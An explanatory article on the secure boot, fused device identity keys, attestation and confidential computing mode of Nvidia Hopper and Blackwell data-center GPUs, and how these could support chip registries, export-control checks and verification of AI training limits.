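# Security features of Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell data-center GPUs and their use in AI governance

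## What the chips are and why they carry security features

Hopper and Blackwell are two generations of data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A GPU runs thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia first sold such chips for drawing images, and AI developers now use them to train and run large models. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs check their own firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) when they power on. Each GPU holds a unique secret key. The GPUs can run a customer's work so that the owner of the machine cannot read it, and they can sign a report on their own state. Nvidia built these features for customers who rent computing from a cloud company. Analysts and lawmakers have since proposed using the features to enforce export rules and to check compliance with international limits on AI.

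### The Hopper and Blackwell parts

The table lists the main parts and how far each supports confidential computing, the mode that hides a customer's work from the machine's operator. The last column is based on Nvidia's August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025) and the 2026 list in Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*.

| Part | What it is | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | The first Hopper GPU, with 80 GB of memory | Early access July 2023, general release February 2024 |
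| H200 | The Hopper processor with more memory | On both lists |
| H20 | A slower Hopper GPU for the Chinese market, within earlier US export limits | On the 2025 list |
| B100 | A Blackwell GPU for servers with Intel or AMD processors | On neither list |
| B200 | A faster Blackwell GPU for the same kind of server | General release August 2025 |
| GB200 NVL72 | A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Grace processors | On neither list |

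The rack in the last row has Blackwell GPUs like the others, but confidential computing also requires a central processor (CPU) that can seal off part of its own memory. The rack's Grace CPU cannot do this, though recent server CPUs from Intel and AMD can. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia finalized the Grace design before Arm, whose processor architecture Grace uses, had finished its specification for the feature.

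Hopper and Blackwell are no longer Nvidia's newest generations. The company presented their successor, Vera Rubin, in January 2026 and confirmed in its results of 17 November 2026 that the Vera Rubin rack had shipped. The rack joins 72 Rubin GPUs to 36 Vera CPUs, and Vera supports confidential computing, which its predecessor Grace did not. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), Nvidia director Dion Harris claims the result is the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment".

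Sales are shifting to Vera Rubin only gradually. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Vera Rubin earned nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue in its first quarter of production shipments, while sales of Blackwell Ultra, the later and faster Blackwell version, were still growing. Given these sales and those since 2022, Hopper and Blackwell very probably make up most of the Nvidia computing power now in use for AI. A policy that covers chips already in use must therefore work with the features of these two generations. China is a partial exception for new sales, since Nvidia assumes no data-center computing revenue from there in its forecast for the following quarter, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026).

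### The cloud customer's problem

Suppose that a hospital rents a GPU from a cloud company to run an AI model over its patients' scans. The hospital can encrypt the scans while they travel over the network and while they are stored on the cloud company's disks. But an ordinary processor has to work on unencrypted data, so the scans are readable in memory while the model runs. The cloud company controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Many servers also contain a small second computer for remote maintenance, with its own network connection and extensive access to the rest of the machine, which may give the company's technicians another way to reach the scans.

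A bank with customers' account records has the same problem, and for both it is partly legal. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), cites the US laws on health and financial data (HIPAA and GLBA) and the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR). AI companies also have to protect their trained models, which are valuable and can be copied by an operator who can read memory. When Nvidia announced the general release for the H100, it wrote that many customers "cannot risk placing their data in the cloud". Nvidia was selling the remedy and didn't say how many customers this meant, but the gap in protection is real.

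CPU makers closed part of that gap first. AMD and Intel both sell processors that isolate a virtual machine and encrypt its memory so the host cannot read it. This did little for AI while the heavy computation ran on a GPU outside the protected area. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, links Nvidia's move into confidential computing to the shift of work from CPUs to GPUs, and above all to the growth of large language models.

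The hardware came well before the software. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* dates the chip's arrival to late 2022 and the first software support to July 2023, when an update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs, provided an early-access version. The white paper's revision history puts general release at 23 February 2024, but Nvidia's *Confidential Compute* dates the public announcement to 25 April. The general release allowed one GPU per virtual machine, which is enough to run a modest model but far too little to train a large one. Nvidia later opened a protected mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. Mandakolathur's Blackwell update to the white paper is dated 14 August 2025, and in the same month Nvidia declared the feature generally available on the B200, again for one GPU at a time. The 2026 list also shows the B200 in multi-GPU use.

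Nvidia activated a dormant capability through new firmware and drivers after the first H100s had gone on sale. Several of the policy proposals rely on Nvidia being able to do something similar again.

### Six ideas from cryptography

The features use a few standard techniques, the simplest being the **hash**. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a 64-digit result beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and one beginning 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files whose hashes match can be treated as identical. Engineers use the word "measurement" for the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

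A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but it leaves open who wrote the file. A **digital signature** fills that gap with a pair of keys: the signer keeps the private key and publishes the other. Here is a toy version of one scheme, RSA. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a message whose hash is 4, she raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

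4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the published numbers:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4 on division by 33.

That is the hash of the message, so the signature is valid. If somebody substitutes a message whose hash is 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. A forger needs the secret 7, and working it out requires factoring 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy here, but nobody knows how to factor numbers hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time. Nvidia's GPUs use elliptic-curve arithmetic instead, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks the signature.

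A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, which the key alone does not show. A **certificate chain** is a series of certificates in which each one certifies the key that signed the next. When a browser opens a bank's website, it receives a certificate for the bank's key, signed by a certificate company. A second certificate, signed by a higher authority, certifies the company's key. The browser checks each signature in turn until it reaches the higher authority's public key, which came with the browser. For an Nvidia GPU, the chain ends at Nvidia's own certificate authority, and a valid chain shows that Nvidia made the chip.

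Suppose program A checks program B before B may run, and B then checks program C. Nothing checks A, so an attacker who can replace A can make it accept a corrupt B, which can then let anything through. A is the **root of trust**, the fixed hardware and code whose correctness every later check depends on. Designers therefore put it where nobody can rewrite it. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have theirs on the chip itself, and the checks on their firmware begin there.

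**Attestation** is how a machine gives a remote party signed evidence of what it is and how it is configured. For example, a company that wants to run a secret model on a rented GPU can upload the model in encrypted form and keep the decryption key. The GPU produces an attestation report, which is a signed list of its measurements, and a verifier (the party or program that checks the report) compares them with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware. The company releases the key only if the measurements match. Nvidia describes this arrangement for Blackwell, where the check usually runs once, at start-up, and so does not slow the model's later answers.

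A **trusted execution environment** is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. The hospital would run its model inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts, and attach a GPU in confidential computing mode. An administrator at the cloud company who copied the virtual machine's memory would get only encrypted data. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, includes attestation in its definition of confidential computing. Without a signed report, the hospital would have only the cloud company's word that the isolated environment existed.

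### Why governments took an interest

The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips to China, but some still get there. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a New York Times report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, and a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on in lots of a handful to 10,000 GPUs, and disappears. Moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow is called diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Nvidia To Use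 Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would require cloud firms outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its monitoring tool by 30 November 2026, to help against "possible smuggling and diversion". A key inside a chip could identify it after it leaves the first destination recorded in customs papers, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to check its location.

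The other interest is more speculative. If states ever agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, each will want evidence that the others are complying, but none will want to hand over its models and data to provide it. The largest training runs take many thousands of data-center GPUs, so computing is a natural thing to measure, and a chip that can sign statements about its own configuration while keeping its user's data secret might provide that evidence. There are proposals to reuse Nvidia's features to verify a chip's location, to stop a chip from running without a licence, and to verify treaty limits on training. All three uses change who the likely attacker is. A cloud company that breaks into its own GPUs to read a hospital's scans risks losing its customers, but a smuggler or a state evading a treaty has physical possession of the chips and a strong motive to break their security.

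## Secure boot: how the GPU checks its own firmware

An operator who could rewrite a GPU's firmware could remove any rule the firmware enforces. The operator has the opportunity to try because the machine is in its own building. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM and Ohio State University, assumes an attacker who can overwrite the firmware stored on the card, install a different version, or remove the GPU from the server.

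Nvidia's secure boot prevents the GPU from running firmware that lacks a valid signature. When the GPU powers on, code that nobody can rewrite checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware then checks the next piece.

### The start-up chain

An Nvidia engineer wrote in the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* that the chain starts with an external security chip, if the card has one. It continues through three small processors on the GPU, first the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), then the GPU System Processor (GSP) and finally the Secure Processor (SEC2).

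| Firmware | Where the GPU gets it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the card | The external chip, where fitted, and then the FSP's boot ROM |
| First mutable code of the GSP | The driver on the server | The FSP |
| Resource manager of the GSP | The driver on the server | The first mutable code |
| SEC2 firmware | Not public | Not public, though the GSP starts SEC2 |

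The external chip is a CEC1736 from the American company Microchip. It starts before the GPU and controls the card's flash memory, which stores firmware while the power is off. Updates to the flash have to go through this chip. At start-up, it reads the FSP's firmware, checks its signature and loads it. In its product brief for the H100 card, Nvidia (2022) lists secure boot with such a chip as a supported feature.

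Other cards may lack the external chip. During a shortage of an earlier Microchip part, Nvidia told customers that it would also sell several cards from Ampere, the generation before Hopper, without one. These cards still had secure boot, and Nvidia wrote that the root of trust inside the GPU was "expected to be sufficient for most customers". A policy for all Hopper and Blackwell GPUs should therefore rely on the checks inside the GPU and treat the external chip as an extra.

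Those checks begin in the FSP's boot ROM, a memory whose contents Nvidia sets when it makes the chip. The code in this ROM checks the FSP's firmware, even if the external chip has already checked it. Not even Nvidia can rewrite the ROM afterward, so it couldn't fix a mistake there in chips it had already sold.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and runs independently of the server's CPU. It finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads, so nothing in the operating system can interfere beforehand. The documentation calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust, while the engineer in the forum thread considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts earlier. Both descriptions are consistent with the same boot sequence, in which an attacker who got past the external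 chip would still have to get past the boot ROM.

The GSP comes next. It sets up the GPU and manages its resources, and it needs two programs to do so. The first mutable code is a loader. It is "mutable" because Nvidia can issue a new version of it, which it can't do with a ROM. The resource manager is the main control program. Both arrive with the driver, the software on the server through which the operating system uses the GPU. Gu and colleagues followed the process on an H100:

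1. The driver unpacks the two programs and puts them in ordinary, unprotected system memory.
2. It sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the first mutable code, a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the first mutable code and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the code starts.
4. The first mutable code reserves some of the GPU's memory, copies the resource manager into it and checks that program too.
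5. It directs the GSP to the resource manager's first instruction, and the control program starts.

After loading, hardware prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur in their Nvidia white paper.

### Why the driver can supply the firmware

The signature check doesn't depend on who delivers the file, so the driver can deliver these programs even though the operator controls the server and can change anything on it. If the operator alters one byte of the resource manager, Nvidia's signature no longer matches. If the driver delivers the wrong file or no file, the GPU has no control program and can't do useful work.

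If the FSP checked the first mutable code in system memory and then copied it, an operator could swap the file between the two steps. Copying the code before checking it prevents this, as long as the operator can't alter the copy.

Because the message includes the public key, a valid signature alone does not prove that Nvidia signed the firmware. An operator could write its own firmware, sign it with its own private key and send the matching public key. The FSP must therefore have some other way to recognize Nvidia's key. Chip designers commonly store a hash of the maker's key in the chip for this purpose. The Linux kernel documentation specifies the hash algorithm (SHA-384) and the signature scheme (RSA with a key of about 3,000 bits) but does not cover how the FSP recognizes the key.

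This design lets Nvidia publish driver code without giving up control of the firmware. The documentation accompanies Nova, an open-source Linux driver that anyone can read and modify, but a modified Nova can still load only Nvidia-signed programs onto the GPU. Delivering firmware through the driver also lets Nvidia replace most of the GPU's control software with an ordinary driver update, without changing the flash memory.

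### What outsiders have had to infer

SEC2 does most of its known work in confidential computing mode, where it decrypts and verifies data arriving from the CPU. How it starts is less clear. The forum engineer said it comes after the GSP in the chain, but outsiders can't observe the handover because it happens inside the GPU. When a developer asked about SEC2 in another thread, *About CE and SEC2*, the reply was "Unfortunately, we do not document these further."

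Gu and colleagues observed the driver's side of the process by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source kernel driver, recording the messages it sent, and extracting certificates and attestation reports. The GPU's firmware is closed, so to work out how the processors divide the work, they relied on Nvidia's patents, a 2023 conference talk and inferences from the driver's messages. In the talk, Nvidia staff said the FSP sets up confidential computing mode and performs attestation, but in the patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues leave the question open and argue that it doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has to trust both anyway, but someone who wants an outside auditor to review the attestation code would need to know which processor runs it.

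The study's analysis of the driver suggests that, from Blackwell on, the GSP can also start through SEC2, much as it does through the FSP. The researchers think Nvidia is probably gathering early security functions in SEC2. However, they ran their experiments on H100s and inferred the Blackwell change from the driver's code alone.

More direct evidence suggests that Blackwell data-center chips don't use SEC2 for secure boot. According to the Linux kernel documentation, loading the GSP's firmware on Hopper and Blackwell doesn't involve SEC2. According to a comment in a driver source file copyrighted by Nvidia (2026), the FSP handles secure boot directly on both generations. The route through SEC2 may belong to a different Blackwell product. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a small Nvidia desktop computer posted an error log in which "SEC2 secure boot" timed out, and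 the failing function's name ends in GB20B, apparently the code name of the desktop's chip. If that is right, the researchers found a real route in the code, but a B200 starts the same way as an H100.

Ampere GPUs already started through SEC2, whose boot ROM checked a loader that then loaded the resource manager. Whichever route the GPU uses, code fixed in the chip makes the first check and every later program needs Nvidia's signature, so the uncertainty about SEC2 doesn't affect who controls the firmware.

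### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature, but it doesn't record which signed version the GPU loaded. Measured boot does this by recording a hash of the loaded firmware. Nvidia describes the H100's boot process as both secure and measured.

The records go into special registers, small storage slots in the hardware. The forum engineer describes them as registers "whose measurements can be extended". In the usual method, a new measurement doesn't replace the old value. The hardware joins the two and hashes the result:

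new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Suppose a GPU loads program A and then program B. The register's final value depends on both programs and their order. If B is malicious, it can add further measurements, but it can't hide its presence by restoring the value from before it was loaded, because it would have to find an input that produces exactly that hash.

If Nvidia finds a flaw in firmware it has already signed, it can release a corrected version, but its signature on the old one remains valid. Secure boot will therefore accept the flawed firmware unless the GPU also has a rule against old versions. Measured boot won't block it either, but it will record the firmware's hash, so a verifier who later requests the record can refuse to trust that GPU.

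Nvidia does try to prevent a return to old firmware versions in some cases. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing mode should resist. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, once an HGX Hopper server has moved to firmware 1.8.0, Nvidia does not support a return to 1.7.1 or older. This could mean that the hardware blocks the older versions or only that Nvidia won't help customers who install them, and a regulator would need to know which.

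### With confidential computing turned off

Secure boot works whether or not confidential computing mode is on. It is also the older feature. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes firmware checks after a reset on GPUs up to Ampere. The H100 product brief listed secure boot in November 2022, eight months before the first confidential computing software came out.

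On Hopper and Blackwell, the firmware checks appear to run whether or not confidential computing mode is on. Every start goes through the FSP, and the mode is one of several stored settings, alongside memory error correction and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", and they treat confidential computing as a feature built on top. Gu and colleagues describe secure boot as something that confidential computing enforces, which could suggest that the checks depend on the mode. The mode needs the checks, but nothing in Nvidia's or the kernel developers' descriptions suggests that the checks stop when an operator turns the mode off.

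The GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack can't use confidential computing because of the rack's Grace CPUs, but they check their firmware like other Blackwell GPUs. A rule written into signed firmware could therefore reach more chips than one that relied on confidential computing.

### What Nvidia's signature can enforce

Suppose Nvidia changed the resource manager so that a GPU slowed down without a valid licence. To remove the rule, a smuggler would have to edit the program, and the first mutable code would then reject the edited version. Getting around that check would require Nvidia's private signing key or a flaw in the checking code. Without one of these, only Nvidia can change what the firmware enforces, even on a chip that has changed owners several times.

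Because Nvidia holds the signing key, a government that wanted a rule in the firmware would have to persuade the company or compel it by law. Foreign buyers would have to trust that neither Nvidia nor the government had added anything harmful, since the firmware is closed-source and they can't easily check it. Anyone who stole the key could sign firmware that the GPUs would accept.

Nvidia signs the firmware, but the operator chooses which driver to install, and the GSP's firmware comes with the driver. A smuggler who heard that the next driver would contain a licence rule could keep the current one, whose signature would still be valid. To apply the rule to chips already in use, Nvidia would have to find a way to make the old versions stop working, or make updates valuable enough that operators install them. Blocking rollback to older versions helps only after the operator has installed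 the new one.

The Linux kernel documentation describes an interface in the FSP for reading and changing stored settings without a firmware update. Two GPUs can therefore run identical signed firmware and behave differently. If a policy depended on such a setting, Nvidia would have to restrict who can change it, and a verifier would need measurements of both the setting and the firmware.

Secure boot also finishes before the customer's programs start. Those programs don't need Nvidia's approval, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say existing ones should work unchanged even in confidential computing mode. An H100 analysing scans for a hospital in Ohio and one that a shell company has shipped to Shenzhen to train a language model can load the same firmware and pass the same checks.

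## Device identity: the fused key and its certificates

Nvidia writes a unique private key, called the device identity key, into each Hopper and Blackwell GPU during manufacture. A cloud customer or a regulator needs this key to recognize a particular chip, because secure boot doesn't distinguish between H100s with the same firmware.

### The key in the fuses

Nvidia stores the key in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that factory equipment sets permanently, so neither Nvidia nor a later owner can give the GPU a new identity. Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate for the matching public key, as Edgeless Systems describes for the H100.

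Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims that Blackwell GPUs never expose the fused key to software, firmware or the server. Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's patents, in which only the SEC2 processor can access the key. They also found that the H100's device identity certificate corresponds to the boot ROM of another processor, the GSP. On either account, an operator can't read the key by installing a different driver.

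Nvidia's claim covers the GPU and the server around it, but doesn't address whether the factory equipment that wrote the key kept a copy. A hospital that rents a GPU can probably ignore this possibility, since it has to trust Nvidia's hardware anyway, but a foreign government might not be able to, because anyone with a copy could imitate that GPU from an ordinary computer.

### Why new firmware means a new attestation key

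The GPU doesn't sign its reports with the device identity key. It signs them with an attestation key, which it derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. A toy version shows the effect. Suppose that a GPU's secret is 58 and its firmware has the measurement 12. The GPU multiplies the two numbers, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder:

58 × 12 = 696, which leaves 90.

The attestation key is 90. If Nvidia changes the firmware and the measurement becomes 13, the same GPU gets a different key:

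58 × 13 = 754, which leaves 47.

Another GPU, with the secret 61 and the original firmware, would get 25. A real GPU uses far longer numbers and a function that is impractical to reverse, so an attacker who learned the attestation key couldn't work out the fused secret.

The device identity key then signs a certificate for the new attestation key. This certificate also contains a firmware ID, which a verifier checks against the attestation report, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results of an attestation check. For BlueField-3, a network processor, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes one certificate that contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable code, and another that contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward.

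This arrangement limits the damage from a firmware flaw. Suppose an attacker exploits version 1 of the firmware and copies the attestation key. The attacker can sign reports with any measurements, including those of the corrected version 2. But the certificate for the stolen key contains the firmware ID of version 1, so a verifier who compares that ID with the reported measurements will reject the forgery. When the GPU loads version 2, it derives a new key that the attacker doesn't have.

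This works only if the flawed program is among those that affect the key. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU mixes in "specific firmware measurements", so correcting a program outside that set would leave the attestation key unchanged. A flaw that exposed the fused secret itself would be worse, because the attacker could derive the attestation key for every future firmware version.

A list of chips must record their device identity keys, because attestation keys change with ordinary updates.

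### The five certificates

On an H100, five certificates link the current attestation key to Nvidia, according to Gu and colleagues.

| Certificate | What it certifies | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's top-level key | The root key itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | The authority for a GPU model | The root authority | The driver |
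| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | The model authority | The driver |
| Device identity | One GPU's device identity key | The provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Attestation | That GPU's current attestation key | The device identity key | The GPU |

Gu and colleagues state who signs three of the five certificates, and the order of the chain implies who signs the other two, the model and provisioner certificates. The GPU has to supply the bottom two certificates in the chain because they differ from chip to chip. Many GPUs can share the upper three, so Nvidia can distribute those with the driver.

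Because the certificate chain has several levels, Nvidia can keep the root key away from the factory. Nvidia's documentation for its rack switches describes a comparable authority that certifies devices directly, with multiple instances for each manufacturing facility. If the GPU chain works the same way, someone who stole one instance's key could certify fake GPUs, but Nvidia could revoke that instance's certificate without replacing the root. Genuine GPUs certified by that instance would then fail the check too.

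The root certificate needs special treatment because it is self-signed. Anyone can make a key, write "Nvidia" on a certificate and sign it with that key. An operator with a modified driver could then create a false model certificate, a false provisioner certificate and a false GPU that existed only in software, and every signature in the chain would be valid.

The verifier therefore discards the root certificate from the driver and uses a copy it already has. The false model certificate lacks a signature from Nvidia's real root key, so the chain now fails verification. The verifier can accept the other certificates from an untrusted driver because it can check each one against the certificate above it.

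Nvidia (2023) publishes the device root certificate and two levels of intermediate certificates on a public website. For some products, such as the switch trays of Vera Rubin racks, it also publishes hashes of the certificates (Nvidia, *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*). A regulator could compare its copy of a certificate with the published hash, ideally retrieving the hash over a connection that the operator doesn't control.

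### Checking for revoked certificates

A certificate with a valid signature can still be unsafe to accept, for example if someone has extracted the GPU's private key. Nvidia can't recall every copy of a certificate when it learns of such a problem, so it runs an online service that gives each certificate's current status.

The service uses the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends an identifier for the certificate, and Nvidia returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier makes several such requests as it works up the chain from the device identity certificate.

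The replies expire. A sample in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, dated 11 September 2024, is valid for 24 hours. An operator who controls the network could save a "good" reply and present it again before it expires, even if Nvidia has since revoked the certificate. To prevent this, the verifier can include a random number in its request and check that the reply contains the same number. The protocol makes this number optional and the sample request omits it, so a regulator should require it.

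Nvidia controls the certificate status service and the answers it returns. Nvidia's list of results includes a reason for each revocation and a separate warning for certificates on hold, a suspension that the certificate authority may later lift. Intel offers a verifier that customers can run locally instead of sending GPU reports to Nvidia for checking, but it still depends on Nvidia for certificate status and reference measurements.

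Nvidia also learns from each request which certificate someone is checking and when. This could matter to a government that wanted to inspect a competitor's chips without informing an American company.

The verifier still decides whether to trust a GPU. A regulator could keep its own list of GPUs it no longer trusts and reject them even if Nvidia's service returned "good". It could also accept a GPU whose certificate Nvidia had revoked, though it would need other evidence that the key was safe. Revoking a certificate doesn't by itself stop the GPU from computing, so revocation is of limited use as a sanction.

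### A regulator challenges one GPU

Suppose a US regulator has a list of 1,000 GPUs that a cloud company in Malaysia has bought, along with each GPU's public device identity key. The regulator wants to check GPU number 417.

1. The regulator generates a random number and sends it to the company.
2. The company's server passes the number to GPU 417.
3. The GPU puts the number in an attestation report and signs the report with its attestation key.
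4. The company returns the report with the GPU's certificates.
5. The regulator checks the certificates up to its own copy of Nvidia's root and asks for their revocation status.
6. It compares the device identity key with entry 417, then checks the report's signature and the random number.

The random number prevents the company from selling the GPU and then answering the regulator with a recorded reply. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* specifies a 256-bit number for the switches in GB200 racks. At that length, the regulator will in practice never send the same number twice, so a report with the right number must be new.

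A correct reply proves that something with GPU 417's key signed it after the regulator sent the challenge. If nobody has extracted the key, the signer is GPU 417. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's confidential computing isn't meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, so the regulator can't rule out extraction. But an attacker would have to extract each chip's key separately, because every GPU has its own.

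For the same reason, one GPU can't produce another's reply. If the company has sold 60 of its 1,000 GPUs, the remaining 940 can't give the regulator the 60 missing replies.

But the company might still get replies from the GPUs it has sold. It could receive the challenge in Malaysia, forward it over the internet to a buyer in Shenzhen and send back a valid report, since the signature would be the same in either place. The regulator needs other evidence to detect this, such as how long the reply took.

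The reply also doesn't identify the GPU's owner. Nvidia's list of results covers the hardware model, driver and firmware versions, secure boot and debugging state, but not ownership or location. The GPU has no record of who bought it, so its replies would stay the same if the company sold the data center.

Chips that don't reply are the harder problem. A missing reply could mean that a GPU is in Shenzhen, or that it is broken, in storage or disconnected from the network. If about 5% of the company's GPUs are normally out of service, the regulator would expect around 50 missing replies, and the company could sell 50 working GPUs and claim they were awaiting repair.

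Cryptography can't settle that claim. The regulator would need a rule requiring the company either to get a reply from each GPU within, say, 30 days or to show the hardware to an inspector. Even then, a broken GPU couldn't prove its identity, so the inspector would have to rely on its label.

### Printed serial numbers

A customs officer can open a crate and read the serial number on a card's label without powering the card. To check the card's cryptographic identity, she would have to install it in a suitable server, start the server and load a driver, which is impractical for a shipment of 10,000 GPUs at a port.

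Labels are also easy to copy or remove. The shell companies that Erich Grunewald described to Transformer relabel chips before shipping them on. A cloud company could sell a working GPU, move its label to a broken one and pass any inspection that only counted labels. An inspector who could start the relabeled GPU would detect the swap from its device identity key, because the key stays with the chip.

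The operator's software may be able to alter a serial number sent electronically, so a regulator should accept the number only if it comes with a signature that can be traced to the chip's fused key. The printed label and the key work best together, because the label can identify GPUs that are in crates or no longer work, while the key can identify GPUs in use.

### What a registry would need

A registry linking GPUs to buyers would first need Nvidia to supply each GPU's device identity certificate, printed serial number and first buyer's name. Nvidia must handle each public key to certify it, so it could record the key then. Linking the key to a serial number and an order may require changes in the factory.

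The first buyer is often not the final user. A server maker might install eight GPUs in one machine and sell it to a distributor, who sells it to a cloud company. Each of them would have to report which GPUs changed hands, when, and where they were going. The registry would also need records of repairs, because a replacement GPU has a different key, and of scrapped GPUs, which would otherwise look like missing ones. GB200 racks could have more entries, since components of their switches have their own identity keys.

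Owners of GPUs already in use could enrol them by submitting a signed reply to a challenge. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware standards, has drafted part of a general method, in which a device can send a request for a new certificate, signed only by the key to be certified. A key made in software could sign such a request too, so the regulator should also demand the certificate chain to Nvidia's root. Nvidia lets customers add their own certificate chains to ConnectX-9, one of its network cards. If GPUs had the same feature, a regulator could add its own certificate after enrolment.

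A smuggler wouldn't enrol their GPUs. The regulator could still count the GPUs that no owner had claimed, but only if Nvidia supplied a complete list of the ones it had certified.

The registry would contain public keys but no private keys, so a thief who copied it couldn't use it to impersonate a GPU. But the thief would learn how many chips each company had bought, which many buyers would prefer to keep secret.

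A shell company could still register under a false name, and a GPU's signature cannot correct a false sales record. The registry would be more useful after a seizure. If officials found an H100 in Shenzhen and could start it, they could use its certificate to identify the last registered buyer, even if a smuggler had replaced every label on the card.

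## Confidential computing mode: what it encrypts and isolates

Confidential computing mode is meant to stop a cloud company from reading the data on a GPU it rents out, such as the scans a hospital is processing on an H100. The mode encrypts data traveling between the CPU and the GPU, and it blocks the rest of the server from accessing most of the GPU's memory. The device identity key lets the hospital check that the H100 is genuine, but it doesn't keep the cloud company from reading the scans.

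The mode is off by default. The operator turns it on by changing a setting stored on the card, and the change takes effect at the next reset.

### One job, from reset to erasure

Suppose that the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine with one H100 and runs its model over a batch of scans. Nertney and Mandakolathur and Gu and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The GPU resets, checks its firmware and closes a protected region of its memory to the CPU and to other GPUs.
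2. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the hospital's virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU.
3. The driver and the GPU each derive session keys from the secret. These are temporary keys that last only for this job.
4. The hospital checks the GPU's attestation report before it runs any programs.
5. The driver encrypts the scans and puts them in a shared buffer. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into its protected region.
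6. The GPU runs the model, encrypts the results and returns them through the buffer.
7. When the job ends, the GPU deletes the session keys and erases the protected memory.

In step 2, the driver and the GPU have to agree on a secret over a connection that the cloud company can monitor. They use a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, the numbers 2 and 11 are public, the driver secretly picks 3 and the GPU secretly picks 4. Each raises 2 to the power of its own secret, divides by 11 and sends the remainder to the other:

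2³ = 8, so the driver sends 8.

2⁴ = 16, which leaves 5, so the GPU sends 5.

Each then does the same with the number it received:

5³ = 125, which leaves 4.

8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

Both now have the secret 4. The company has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5, but with numbers of realistic size it can't practically work out the secret from them. It could still try to agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU, and pass messages between them. SPDM, the standard for the exchange, lets a device sign its part, so the driver can check that it is communicating with a GPU that has a valid certificate.

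On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from the secret, according to a list by Gu and colleagues. Of these, 32 protect bulk copies, because each of the eight copy engines available for secure transfers uses different keys for each direction and for two levels of software privilege. Another six protect messages and data exchanged with the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, and six protect what the driver sends to SEC2. Because the keys differ, an operator can't pass off an encrypted message from one channel as valid on another.

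### The shared buffer

The CPU blocks devices from the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the GPU can't fetch the scans directly. The driver instead passes them through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the operator can all read. The scans are encrypted while they are in the buffer, so the operator can copy only encrypted data.

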